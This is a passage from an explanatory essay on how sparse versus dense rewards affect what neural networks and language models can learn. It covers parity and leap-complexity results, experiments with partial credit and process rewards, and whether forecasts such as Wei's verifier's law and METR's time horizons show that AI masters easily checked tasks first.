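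Even for a capable model, the chance of success falls quickly as the number of steps grows. *Bootstrapping LLMs to Reason over Longer Horizons via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) analyses a simplified model of training in which an answer is correct only if every step is correct. If only the final result is rewarded, the number of attempts needed for each update grows exponentially with the number of steps. A model that gets each step right half the time completes 20 steps about once in a million attempts. At 90% per step, it succeeds 12% of the time, which is often enough to learn from. In the same analysis, training on gradually longer problems works about as well as rewarding every step.

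Delay may still matter more for language models than it does for GORP. *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* compares tasks that have identical decision rules and differ only in how many actions they require. Greater length alone made training severely unstable. Training on shorter versions was more stable, and the resulting models also did better on longer ones. The paper attributes the instability partly to the difficulty of exploring and partly to the difficulty of working out which actions deserve credit. GORP avoids the credit problem by testing one decision at a time with everything before it fixed, whereas ordinary training adjusts the model's behaviour at every step at once.

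## Can gradient training miss a skill until its parts are learned?

Neural networks learn by gradient descent in both pretraining and reinforcement learning. A network computes its output using adjustable numbers called weights. After each batch of examples, the training algorithm calculates the gradient, which lists, for each weight, how much the error would change if that weight increased slightly. It then adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. A network with a billion weights therefore gets a billion numbers as feedback at each step, while an evolutionary algorithm gets one score per candidate. But for some tasks, almost none of the gradient's feedback depends on what the network is supposed to learn.

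### Parity

The standard example is parity. Someone secretly chooses k of n bits, and the network must learn from examples to predict whether an odd number of the chosen bits are ones. The mathematics is simpler if ones are written as −1 and zeros as +1, because the answer is then the product of the chosen bits.

Suppose the answer is x₁x₂x₃, and a network has found two of the three bits and answers x₁x₂. It is right when x₃ is +1, which is half the time, so it does no better than chance. The same is true of every other wrong subset, so in parity, as in Needle, a near miss scores no higher than any other wrong answer.

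Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, proved that gradients have the same weakness. Let p(x) be the network's output and h(x) the right answer, and let the error be half the squared difference between them. The gradient for a weight w is then

average of p(x) × ∂p/∂w − average of h(x) × ∂p/∂w

Only the second term depends on the secret subset. It is the correlation between the right answer and ∂p/∂w, the effect of the weight on the output. Different parities are uncorrelated, so the squares of any function's correlations with all of them add up to at most the function's average square. Let G² be the average square of ∂p/∂w, summed over all the weights. There are 2ⁿ possible subsets, so the squared size of the second term, averaged over subsets, is at most G²/2ⁿ.

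With 30 bits, the part of the gradient that depends on the subset is typically no more than about G/33,000, which is easily masked by the random variation between batches of examples. In the experiments, networks did no better than chance in a reasonable time once there were about 30 bits. A bigger network wouldn't solve this, because the bound applies to any architecture.

The bound doesn't prove that gradient training can never learn parity. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) points out that the right algorithm could reconstruct the subset from the gradients on a list of random inputs. Parity also isn't hard for every method. Barak, Edelman and colleagues note in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022) that Gaussian elimination, a standard way to solve simultaneous equations, finds the subset quickly if the examples contain no errors.

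### Progress beneath a flat curve

If the secret subset is small, there are far fewer possible subsets and the gradient contains a usable signal. Barak and colleagues trained many kinds of network on parities of k bits out of n, with k from two to four and n equal to 10, 20 or 30. Every kind succeeded with suitable settings, and the number of steps grew roughly as n raised to a multiple of k. In most cases the error stayed near chance for a long time and then fell suddenly.

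A single artificial neuron whose weights all start at 1 shows where the signal comes from. The gradient for each weight depends on the right answer, which is the product of the k secret bits, multiplied by that weight's bit. If the bit is in the secret subset, it cancels out and leaves a product of k − 1 bits. Otherwise, it leaves a product of k + 1 bits, which correlates more weakly with the neuron's activity. With 51 bits, two of them relevant, the formula gives gradients of about 0.056 for the relevant weights and 0.0011 for the others. With four relevant bits, the gradients for the relevant weights are only about 0.0011. This is 49 times weaker than with two, so detecting the signal takes about 2,400 times as many examples.

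A long plateau in the error followed by a sudden drop could also mean that training wanders at random until it finds the answer. Several measurements count against this. A random search is more likely to succeed on its first try than on any later one, but none of a million runs finished unusually early. Runs with the same starting weights took similar times even when they saw different examples. And while the error was flat, the largest change in any weight since the start of training grew steadily, in a way that distinguished these runs from runs trained on noise.

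To explain how this happens, Barak and colleagues analyse an idealised network. It divides the bits into k groups with one relevant bit in each, adds up the weighted bits in each group, and multiplies the sums. Each relevant weight grows at a rate equal to the product of the other relevant weights. If there are three groups and every weight starts at 1, the relevant weights at time t equal 1/(1 − t) and the others stay at 1. With 100 bits in each group, this gives:

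| Time | Relevant weights | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50.0% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 50.2% |
| 0.8 | 5 | 53% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 66% |
| 0.95 | 20 | 94% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 100% |

Halfway through, the relevant weights have doubled but accuracy has risen by only 0.2 points. At that stage the other 99 bits largely determine the sign of each sum, and the answer depends on all three signs. A benchmark score at chance is therefore weak evidence that a skill is far from being learned. Weight changes would be harder to interpret in a large language model, because it learns many things at once and its weights move whether or not a particular skill is developing.

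### Staircases and leaps

Now suppose the network must predict x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃. The first term makes x₁ correlate with the answer, so the network finds x₁ from the gradient almost immediately. The only unknown bit in the second term is then x₂, and once the network has found that, the only unknown bit in the third term is x₃. If the target is x₁x₂x₃ alone, the network has to find all three bits together.

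Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, measure this difference with leap complexity. Write the target as a sum of products of bits, and arrange the products so that the largest number of new bits that any one of them introduces is as small as possible. That number is the leap, L. The number of training steps grows roughly as nᴸ⁻¹, or as n if L is 1. With 100 bits, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors, this gives:

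| Target | New bits in each term | Leap | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 100 |
| x₁x₂x₃ | 3 | 3 | 10,000 |
| x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆ | 6 | 6 | 10 billion |
| x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆ | 3, 3 | 3 | 10,000 |

In the last row, one extra term makes training about a million times faster, much as a single click halfway would speed up opening Simon's safe. Most of the training time goes to the largest leap, as most of the time in Jump goes to crossing the gap, so adding more small steps elsewhere barely helps.

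Abbe and colleagues also trained a network of 300 neurons on a target with 100 bits, made up of the products of the first 1, 5, 9 and 14 bits. The error fell in stages with plateaus between them, and the longest stage took on the order of n⁴, or 100 million, steps. Without the three shorter products, the leap would be 14 and the formula would give 10²⁶ steps.

Only part of this has been proved. In 2022 the same three researchers proved that about n steps are enough for a network to learn a staircase like the one in the first row, with rare exceptions. The 2023 paper proves a version of the general rule for two-layer networks with normally distributed inputs and a modified training procedure. The rest is a conjecture, which assumes that the number of relevant bits stays fixed as n grows.

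### Supervising the steps

If the target has no easy terms, a teacher can supply the intermediate answers. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues trained networks to compute the parity of the slopes in several small images, each showing a sloping line. Networks that were also trained on the direction of each slope learned much faster than networks trained only on the final answer. When each example had enough images, the networks trained only on the final answer made no progress, even with eight times as many training steps.

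Wies, Levine and Shashua (2022), in *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks*, proved that labels for intermediate steps can make an otherwise unlearnable task learnable. The task is to compute the parity of half of the input bits. The network learns to write down the parity of each pair of those bits, then of each group of four, and so on until it reaches the answer. Each step depends on only two earlier results, so training time grows polynomially with the number of bits. Without the intermediate labels, it grows exponentially, but the proof of this covers only full gradient descent, which uses the exact gradient over all possible inputs.

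They also tested a standard transformer, the type of network used in today's language models. With 32 bits, it easily learned the task when it had intermediate labels, but learned nothing in over two million training steps without them. Their theorem extends to anything a computer can calculate in polynomial time, if the teacher labels every step of the calculation. They leave open whether a few labels would be enough.

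*Transformers with RL or SFT Provably Learn Sparse Boolean Functions, But Differently* (Lyu, Jia and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar contrast in reinforcement learning. If training rewards every step, the paper's simplified transformer learns parity in a single update. If training rewards only the final answer, the 2017 argument applies, and the useful part of the gradient is exponentially small. The transformer's design makes learning easier because it already restricts each step to the results of the step before.

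A model that has seen worked examples may not need rewards for intermediate steps. In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025) trained transformers to compute the parity of 50 bits. A quarter of the examples showed the running result after each bit, while the rest gave only the answer. After pretraining on around ten million examples, the model's most probable answers were no better than chance. Reinforcement learning with a reward only for the final answer then quickly raised accuracy to 100%.

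The pretrained model had already learned the method but used it only a quarter of the time. Its worked answers were right, while its short answers were guesses and right half the time. If each round of training keeps only correct answers, the odds of a worked answer double each round, so its share rises from 1/4 to 2/5, then 4/7, then 8/11. Accuracy on the most probable answer did not reveal this earlier learning. Sampling many answers would have revealed it, because about 62% of them were correct, compared with 50% from guessing.

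### Easier problems as intermediate steps

Easier problems in the training set can also replace rewards for partial progress within a problem. In *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026) study a task in which a transformer must follow a chain of links to its end and is rewarded only for naming the right endpoint. The transformer learns to follow chains of any length, in time polynomial in the length, if enough training problems start near the end. But when every problem starts far from the end, its behaviour barely changes even after exponentially long training.

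They then trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small language model, on arithmetic problems with linked variables, again rewarding only correct final answers and formatting. They tested it on problems at difficulty level 15.

| Difficulty of training problems | Accuracy at level 15 |
|---|---|
| 15 only | 52.9% |
| 1 to 15 | 96.2% |
| 1 to 10 | 91.6% |

Easy problems still helped when the researchers held constant the number of difficulty levels, the share of the hardest problems and the amount of training, but very easy problems alone weren't enough.

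The size of the gaps between difficulty levels also matters. In *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026) analyse a transformer that can already perform each step and must learn to chain them. If the problems at each level are only a few times longer than those at the last, progress on one level makes the next learnable before training stalls. If the gaps are large, the reward on the next level stays near zero for a long time and then jumps. They found the same pattern when they trained a model to multiply numbers of various lengths.

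A long task with a pass-or-fail result may be learnable early if developers can also train on many slightly shorter versions of it. A forecaster who rates the task only by the progress signals within it could therefore predict that models will learn it later than they actually can.

### Do real skills arrive in this order?

The parity results suggest that if a skill needs several components that the model lacks, and learning only some of them doesn't improve its score, gradient training on that score alone will probably be very slow, and each extra missing component will multiply the time. We can't use these results to predict the order in which models will learn real skills, because nobody has a list of the components of, say, good research judgement, or knows which of them a given model lacks. The parity tasks also use random bits, which rule out partial clues. In real data, a model that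 understands half of an argument can often guess the rest better. Barak and colleagues leave open how far real tasks contain problems like parity.

*What do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) looked for such an order in the pretraining of real language models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters. It used 53 simple tasks, such as turning "run" into "running", and 38 combinations, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING". The order in which models reached 80% accuracy was similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.81. The correlations were much lower when the threshold was a given fraction of each model's own best score.

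In 54 of 76 cases, the combined task emerged no earlier than either of its parts. In 19 it emerged before one of them, and in three it emerged before both. The scoring alone could produce much of this order. A model that gets each of two parts right 80% of the time, with independent errors, gets both right only 64% of the time, so it will reach 80% on the combination later even if combining the parts takes no extra learning. The study is therefore modest evidence that models learn parts first, and it covers only very simple skills.

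Liu and colleagues also predicted the learning curve of a combined task fairly well by comparing the model's internal representation of that task with its representations of other tasks. But they extracted each representation from prompts that the model had answered correctly, so the method can't yet forecast a skill that no model has shown.

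## Do denser rewards teach language models things they could not otherwise learn?

In the parity experiments, transformers that learned nothing from final answers alone learned easily when training also included the intermediate results. Researchers have tried to get the same benefit from reinforcement learning on full-sized language models, but their findings conflict.

Two kinds of feedback, both called "dense" in papers on language models, can replace or supplement the usual pass-or-fail reward. Partial credit grades the finished attempt more finely, for example by the share of tests a program passes. A process reward scores the steps within an attempt, such as each line of a calculation.

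### When a group of attempts teaches nothing

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a widely used way of comparing a model's attempts at the same problem. Each attempt in the group gets a number called its advantage:

advantage = (its reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation

The update makes every token of an attempt more probable if the advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. With eight attempts and pass-or-fail rewards, the advantages are:

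| Correct attempts out of 8 | Advantage of a correct attempt | Advantage of a wrong attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

A problem produces no update if the model always solves it or never solves it. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, 43% of groups of eight attempts contain no success. At 1% the figure is 92%, and at 0.1% it is 99%.

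Partial credit should help here because eight failed attempts can still earn different scores. Process rewards address another weakness of GRPO, which penalises the good steps in a failed attempt along with the bad ones.

The formula also makes partial credit risky. Suppose eight programs all fail, but four pass 30 of their 100 tests and four pass 31. Dividing by the standard deviation gives them advantages of −1 and +1, the same as if four had failed every test and four had passed them all. The update is just as strong, whether or not passing one more test reflects a better program.

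### Tasks that partial credit opened up

Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, wanted tasks that could not have appeared in any model's pretraining data. They used the puzzle game Manufactoria, where players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry, and invented a text language for describing the factories. In one family of puzzles, the factory must accept a robot only if its tape contains a given pattern, such as green, green, red, blue, blue. Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, solved none of these puzzles even with 128 attempts at each (a pass@128 of zero).

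| Reward during training | Result |
|---|---|
| Pass or fail | No progress |
| Share of tests passed | Improves for about 100 steps, then stalls with almost no complete solutions |
| Share of tests passed, then pass or fail | Under 1% complete solutions for about 450 more steps, then a sudden rise to nearly 100% |

Partial credit alone never taught the model to solve the puzzles. It only made complete solutions slightly less rare, and the model then learned from those solutions through the pass-or-fail reward. Each update used 768 attempts, so a success rate of 0.5% would supply about four complete solutions.

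A pass@128 of zero also doesn't prove that the model could never have solved the puzzles. If it failed all 12,800 attempts at the 100 test puzzles, its true success rate could still have been as high as about one in 4,000. But pass-or-fail training made no progress from that starting point, and in practice it worked only after the warm-up.

The long plateau and sudden jump appeared again with a larger model, Nemotron-14B, and when Sun and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to write programs that simulate bouncing balls. In the bouncing-ball task, the model could already solve some of the easiest problems, and a pass-or-fail reward was enough. On a harder family of Manufactoria puzzles, partial credit rose a little and then stalled, and the model never produced a complete solution. The published settings use one random seed throughout, so the results don't show how reliably the warm-up works.

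*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* compares the two kinds of reward on two very narrow tasks. In one, the model had to produce a particular film quotation, and partial credit depended on how many character changes were needed to correct the output. In the other, the model had to solve one problem from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, and a larger language model gave partial credit by checking the solution for five milestones.

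| Model and task | Success before training | After pass-or-fail rewards | After partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, AIME problem | 3.9% | 10.2% | 92.2% |
| Qwen2-7B, quotation | 3.5% | 99.9% | Over 98% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, quotation | 0.48% | 10.0% | 48.8% |
| Qwen2-1.5B, quotation | 0.31% | 0.7% | 7.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, quotation | 0.00% | 0% | 0% |

The paper's table shows that partial credit helped a great deal when success was rare, but did not help the one unmodified model that never produced the quotation in 10,000 samples. This supports a weaker claim than the paper's conclusion that a dense and accurate reward can teach behaviour the original model had almost no chance of producing.

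The mathematics result is also less general than it looks, because the researchers built the reward by hand around the known solution. They gave later milestones more weight so that the model wouldn't stop at the early ones, and deducted points for repeated steps. They even gave the answer 118 a score of 0.6, because a solver gets it by forgetting that two cases overlap (the right answer is 117). Training and testing both used this single problem, so the experiment can't show whether the model became better at mathematics.

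In another version, the researchers first trained the model to avoid the correct answer. When they then trained it with partial credit, its average reward rose to about 0.6, but it never got the problem right. An attempt that reaches all five milestones and then gives a wrong answer earns exactly 0.6, as does the answer 118. The model may therefore have learned almost the whole solution and got stuck just before the end, as the simple evolutionary algorithm does on Jump.

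### Dense rewards that are zero everywhere

Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, tested process rewards on a task that a small model never solved. The model receives a list of the connections in a star-shaped graph with ten branches of ten nodes each, and must write the path from the centre to a named tip. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with a version of GRPO, with two methods that score individual steps, and with one that encourages varied attempts. The model never produced a correct path with any of the four methods.

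The step scores failed because they divide up the credit for final successes, and there were none. To score a step, VinePPO has the model continue several times from just before the step and several times from just after it, then compares the success rates. If no continuation succeeds, every step scores zero. The other step-scoring method, progress rewards, has a separate model write the continuations, but that model never succeeded either. Manufactoria's tests, by contrast, can distinguish between two failed programs.

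Prakash and Buvanesh then used stronger models, which could solve 65% and 85% of the problems, to write the continuations. About half or more of the steps now earned a nonzero score, but training still failed, and the model being trained often ended up repeating the same characters or words. Prakash and Buvanesh suspect that the stronger models worked too differently from the one in training. A step that helps a capable solver may be useless to a model that can't carry out the next one.

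The model did learn a smaller version, with three branches of three nodes, under all four methods. It could already solve this version about 20% of the time. VinePPO needed fewer updates than the GRPO variant. So the process rewards worked as intended once the model had some successes to learn from.

Changing the training problems solved the large version. When half of them had five branches of five nodes, the model learned the full task from pass-or-fail rewards alone. Problems easier than these didn't help. When there were only two branches, the model learned to check two branches and then answer, and when branches had only two nodes, it learned to look the answer up in the list. A mixture of all the sizes also worked, so nobody has to know in advance which size will help.

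Sun and colleagues found that the type of easier problem matters as well as its difficulty. They trained the model on simpler puzzles and then on one of two intermediate families of about equal difficulty, instead of giving partial credit. The model went on to master the target puzzles after training on the family that involved matching patterns on the tape, but the family that treated the colours as binary digits didn't help.

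### Passing more tests is not always progress

Partial credit for passing tests has also failed to give a lasting advantage on ordinary programming problems. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, trained three models on 3,521 problems, using either a pass-or-fail reward or one based on the share of tests passed. In their main comparison, models given partial credit did better early in training, but the final results were almost the same.

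| Model (trained with GRPO) | One attempt: pass or fail | One attempt: share of tests | 16 attempts: pass or fail | 16 attempts: share of tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 40.6% | 40.9% | 57.6% | 55.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 46.4% | 44.2% | 59.1% | 56.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 22.9% | 22.8% | 30.5% | 28.8% |

The first model also learned to solve nearly the same problems under both rewards. The two versions agreed on 97% of the training problems, with both solving 2,650 and both failing 774. Only one version solved each of the remaining 97, and these split almost evenly, 52 to 45, so partial credit didn't teach the model to solve a distinct set of problems that pass-or-fail training had missed. A warm-up like the one in the Manufactoria experiment, with partial credit for the first third of training, also brought no clear gain.

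The reward was dense, since nearly half of the attempts in the groups that produced updates had scores strictly between 0 and 1. Li and colleagues therefore checked whether the updates pointed in a useful direction. On 392 problems where every attempt in a group had failed, they applied one small update based on partial credit and found that the probability of a known correct program hardly changed on average.

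To find out why, they had another language model compare the failed programs with the correct one and separate those that needed only small repairs from those that took the wrong approach. Of the 392 problems, 318 had both types, and in 36.5% of those the best program with a wrong approach passed more tests than the best repairable one. In one example, a brute-force program passed 84% of its tests before it became too slow, while a program with a sounder method and a bug passed fewer. Across all 392 problems, 57.4% of the groups contained both a program with a wrong approach that the update would encourage and a repairable program that it would discourage.

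These labels depend on one model's judgement and one correct program per problem, so they may undercount progress towards other solutions. Still, they suggest why a denser signal might not help. The share of tests passed measures how much of the task a program does now, but a programmer would care more about how much work it still needs.

*Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen, 2026) tested an extreme case of this by adding a dense reward with no useful information. The learners were small networks with memory, not language models. In one game, the network had to find an invisible path across a grid, and any step off the path sent it back to the start.

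| Reward, in addition to 1 for success | Success rates of five networks |
|---|---|
| None | 14–20% |
| 0.1 for each step forward along the path | 26–75% |
| A tiny amount for each return to a familiar square | 2–7% |

The useless reward could total no more than 0.1 per attempt and left the best strategy unchanged, but networks trained with it succeeded much less often than those given no extra reward. In a second game, the same kind of reward did no clear harm. Malegaonkar and colleagues trained each network ten times per reward, so the difference in the first game is unlikely to be chance, but it is unknown how far the result applies to language models.

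### What the extra signals cost

Even an accurate process reward can be a poor use of computation. In *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared methods on equal budgets in 1,668 training runs on six small language models. To compute their main process reward, they cut each solution to a mathematics problem at five points, sampled four continuations from each cut, and credited each segment with the change in the success rate, as VinePPO does.

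After equal numbers of updates, Qwen2.5-1.5B was 1.5 points more accurate with this process reward than with ordinary GRPO. But the continuations took up 91% of the tokens the model generated. For the same number of tokens, the model got 584 updates with GRPO and only 50 with the process reward, and it was 14.3 points less accurate with the process reward. The gap was smaller for equal training time, because generating continuations in bulk takes less time per token than training on them.

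| Source of the step scores | Difference from GRPO at equal tokens | At equal training time |
|---|---|---|
| Four continuations per cut | −14.3 points | −7.8 |
| Two continuations | −11.2 | −5.1 |
| One continuation | −6.8 | −2.2 |
| A small learned predictor of success | −0.4 | −1.2 |

Singh and colleagues isolated the part of the process reward's update that scoring whole attempts could not have produced. It pointed in much the same direction as an independent estimate of what would improve accuracy, with a cosine similarity of 0.84 (1 would mean identical directions). The signal was good, so low fidelity doesn't explain the losses. On problems that the model could often solve anyway, the signal's drawbacks outweighed its benefits.

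Choosing better problems took less compute as a way to avoid groups that provide no learning signal. Favouring problems with a predicted success rate near one half raised accuracy at equal tokens by 0.8 points on Qwen2.5-1.5B and 1.7 on Qwen3-0.6B. Accuracy did not rise significantly on the other four models in the main comparison. Ordinary GRPO with twice the initial learning rate came within half a point of these results, so small gains from any new reward may only reflect a badly tuned comparison run.

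A more favourable estimate comes from He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems with a programming tool and varied the number of process signals in each attempt. A separate model, trained to judge intermediate steps, supplied the signals at evenly spaced points. With k signals, the loss (minus the logarithm of the success rate) followed the curve

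loss = 0.41 × (k + 1)^−0.18 + 0.11

| Signals per attempt | 0 | 1 | 3 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate implied by the curve | 59% | 62% | 65% | 68% |

With the same amount of computation, doubling the number of process signals and halving the number of attempts changed the result by no more than half a point. This suggests that process signals mostly help the model learn more from each attempt, and that developers without them can compensate by sampling more attempts.

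It is unclear how much sampling that would take. He and colleagues also report that dense rewards are worth 1.4 to 2.1 times as many attempts. This is hard to reconcile with their formulas, in which doubling the attempts removes only 7% of the loss that training can remove, while going from no signals to three removes 22%. Variety in the training data mattered more than repetition, since doubling the number of different tasks removed 16% and doubling the number of environments removed 25%. Dense rewards didn't change either effect.

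### Why the results differ

Three differences between the experiments explain much of the disagreement: whether the model ever succeeded at the task before training, whether the extra signal tracked full success, and whether the comparison counted the resources needed to produce the signal.

| Experiment | Success before training | Did the signal track full success? | Was its cost counted? | Effect of the denser reward |
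|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues, pattern puzzles | None seen | Well enough for a warm-up | Almost no extra cost | Opened up the task |
| *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, AIME problem | 3.9% | Yes, by design | No | Large gain |
| Prakash and Buvanesh, large star | None seen | No signal at first | No | None |
| Li and colleagues, programming | Above zero on many problems | Often not | Almost no extra cost | No lasting gain |
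| Singh and colleagues, mathematics | Well above zero | Yes | Yes | Gain per update, loss per token |
| He and colleagues, mathematics with a tool | Above zero | Apparently | Yes, for the trade against attempts | Like having more attempts |
| Malegaonkar and colleagues, useless reward | Low | No | No extra cost | Harm in one game of two |

Some entries are judgements, and the explanation that follows is inference, because no study varied all three factors. When a model already succeeds occasionally, pass-or-fail training is usually enough, so a denser reward mainly reduces the number of attempts needed and is worth using only if it saves more resources than it takes to produce. When the model practically never succeeds, more pass-or-fail training achieves nothing, so a denser reward could be worthwhile even if it takes a lot of resources to produce. Singh and colleagues' result is therefore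 weak evidence about tasks at the edge of a model's ability.

The same reasoning may explain why a warm-up on test scores worked for Manufactoria but not for ordinary programming. At first, the model couldn't solve any of the Manufactoria puzzles in the family. The programming problems varied in difficulty, so learning the easier ones could have helped it solve the harder ones. The Manufactoria tests may also have tracked real progress better, which Sun and colleagues didn't measure. An experiment that used the same unsolved tasks with two kinds of partial credit, one that tracks progress well and one that tracks it poorly, would help to separate the two explanations.

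A signal may also need less fidelity if training relies on it only briefly. The share of tests passed was a poor guide to the complete Manufactoria solution, since training on it alone stalled. But it was good enough to produce the first few successes, after which training switched to the pass-or-fail reward, which credits only complete solutions.

Denser rewards can teach a model something that it would practically never learn from pass-or-fail rewards on the same problems. Training on suitable easier problems also worked for both the star and the Manufactoria puzzles. For a task that current models never solve, a forecaster would therefore want to know whether anyone can usefully score a failed attempt and whether easier versions exist. A model's size doesn't reliably predict which tasks it never solves. Qwen2-7B learned the film quotation from pass-or-fail rewards and the smaller Qwen2-1.5B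 didn't, but the larger and newer Qwen3-8B never produced it.

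## Have tasks with good feedback really been mastered first?

Training experiments show that a good signal can help a model learn a task, but they can't show that signals determined the order in which AI mastered real work, because developers choose what to train on and models carry skills from one task to another. To test that, we have to compare forecasts with what happened.

### What the forecasters said

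Predicting automation from one feature of a task is an old idea. In 2003 the economist David Autor and colleagues divided work into routine tasks, which follow explicit rules, and non-routine ones. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, notes in a review of automation forecasts that their model matched the evidence on demand for labour. That match makes sense for conventional software, because a programmer has to write down every step. Machine learning removed that requirement, and software began to do tasks that the model had classed as non-routine.

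In a 2017 article in *Science*, the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell listed eight signs that a task suits machine learning. One is that the task gives clear feedback, with clearly definable goals and metrics. Others are that large digital datasets of inputs and correct outputs exist or can be created, that some errors are tolerable, and that the task needs no long chains of reasoning that depend on varied background knowledge or common sense.

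Wei proposed his verifier's law in July 2025, and Andrej Karpathy's *Verifiability* followed in November. Karpathy, an AI researcher who co-founded OpenAI, judges a task by how far a model can practise it. The model must be able to start a new attempt, make many attempts, and have an automated process reward each one. He expects rapid progress in mathematics, code and anything that resembles a puzzle with a correct answer, and slower progress in creative work, strategic work and tasks that combine real-world knowledge, context and common sense. Progress on the slower group would have to come from imitation or from skills that happen to generalise.

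| Forecast | Criterion | Property of feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and Mitchell | Clear feedback, goals and metrics | Verifiability and fidelity |
| Wei | Everyone agrees what a good solution is | Verifiability |
| Wei | Checking a solution takes seconds | Feedback cost |
| Wei | Many solutions can be checked at once | Feedback cost |
| Wei | The check closely tracks quality | Fidelity |
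| Wei | Solutions are easy to rank | How finely the final score is graded |
| Karpathy | A new attempt is always possible | Feedback cost |
| Karpathy | Many attempts are affordable | Feedback cost |
| Karpathy | An automated process can reward an attempt | Verifiability |

Neither Wei's conditions nor the other forecasters' criteria require signals during an attempt. The 2017 criterion of clear feedback could include such signals, but a clear result at the end would also satisfy it. Wei's ranking condition comes closest to requiring them, and he adds that averaging over many examples still gives a continuous score when solutions are either right or wrong. That average is useful for tracking a model's progress, but it doesn't help a model that fails every example.

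### Problems with testing them

Wei's main evidence for the law is that most benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has so far solved them. But he also points out that nearly every popular benchmark of the past ten years meets his first four conditions, and that a benchmark that didn't would struggle to become popular. If almost all benchmarks are easy to verify, their results can't show that AI masters such tasks *first*, because there are almost no hard-to-verify benchmarks to compare them with.

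The 2017 rubric should allow a fairer test, since its makers applied it to the whole economy before modern language models existed. In 2018, Brynjolfsson and colleagues expanded it to 23 questions and had crowd workers use it to rate the work activities in O*NET, the US government's database of occupations. Like most such methods, it gives relative ratings without dates, which is enough to test a claim about order.

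No one seems to have published a comparison of those ratings with what language models later learned to do. Epoch AI compared several sets of automation forecasts and found "remarkably little agreement", so the forecasts can't all have been right. It also notes that AI progress has made some of the older assessments out of date. Even if the rubric's overall ratings matched what models learned, they would be weak evidence about feedback, because feedback is only a small part of the rubric.

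One of the original criteria, that long chains of reasoning make a task unsuitable, has clearly held up badly. Mathematics consists almost entirely of such reasoning, yet it became one of the strongest subjects for AI. The criterion about clear feedback has held up better, since mathematical answers are among the easiest to check. This is one example, picked with hindsight, but it illustrates how a forecaster who applied the whole list in 2017 could have rated mathematics as either promising or hopeless.

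### What METR's time horizon measures

METR's time horizon is meant to solve a different problem, putting tasks of very different difficulty on one scale. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced it with 170 tasks in software and research. Skilled people who knew the field but not the particular project attempted the tasks, and METR used their times to set each task's length. METR then had AI models attempt the same tasks and fitted a curve to each model's results, which gives its chance of success on a task of any length. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%.

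The hypothesis compares tasks that are similarly difficult for people, so human time is a natural measure to use, but it tracks difficulty for AI unevenly. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

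The human times are also uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested several ways of allowing for this, and the horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in each. But if the people who set the times were systematically fast or slow by as much as individuals typically differ, every horizon would be off by a factor of 2.3. So the trend is more trustworthy than any single horizon, and a twofold gap between two kinds of task could easily be measurement error.

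The bigger limitation for the question of feedback is that a program scores the tasks. The suite has long and short tasks, but hardly any that are difficult to check, so a rising time horizon doesn't show whether AI mastered verifiable tasks first. The suite is also nearing the limit of what it can measure. In August 2026, METR warned on its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that figures above 16 hours were unreliable.

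### Work that needs judgement

METR addressed both problems in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a 20 November 2026 update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage by MIT Technology Review, describes the results. METR added tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, as well as more open-ended ones. Some abilities were still improving exponentially. In earlier measurements, the time horizon doubled about every four months.

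Models were weaker where the work called for judgement. In one task, they designed new AI evaluations. METR's researchers scored them and considered none useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

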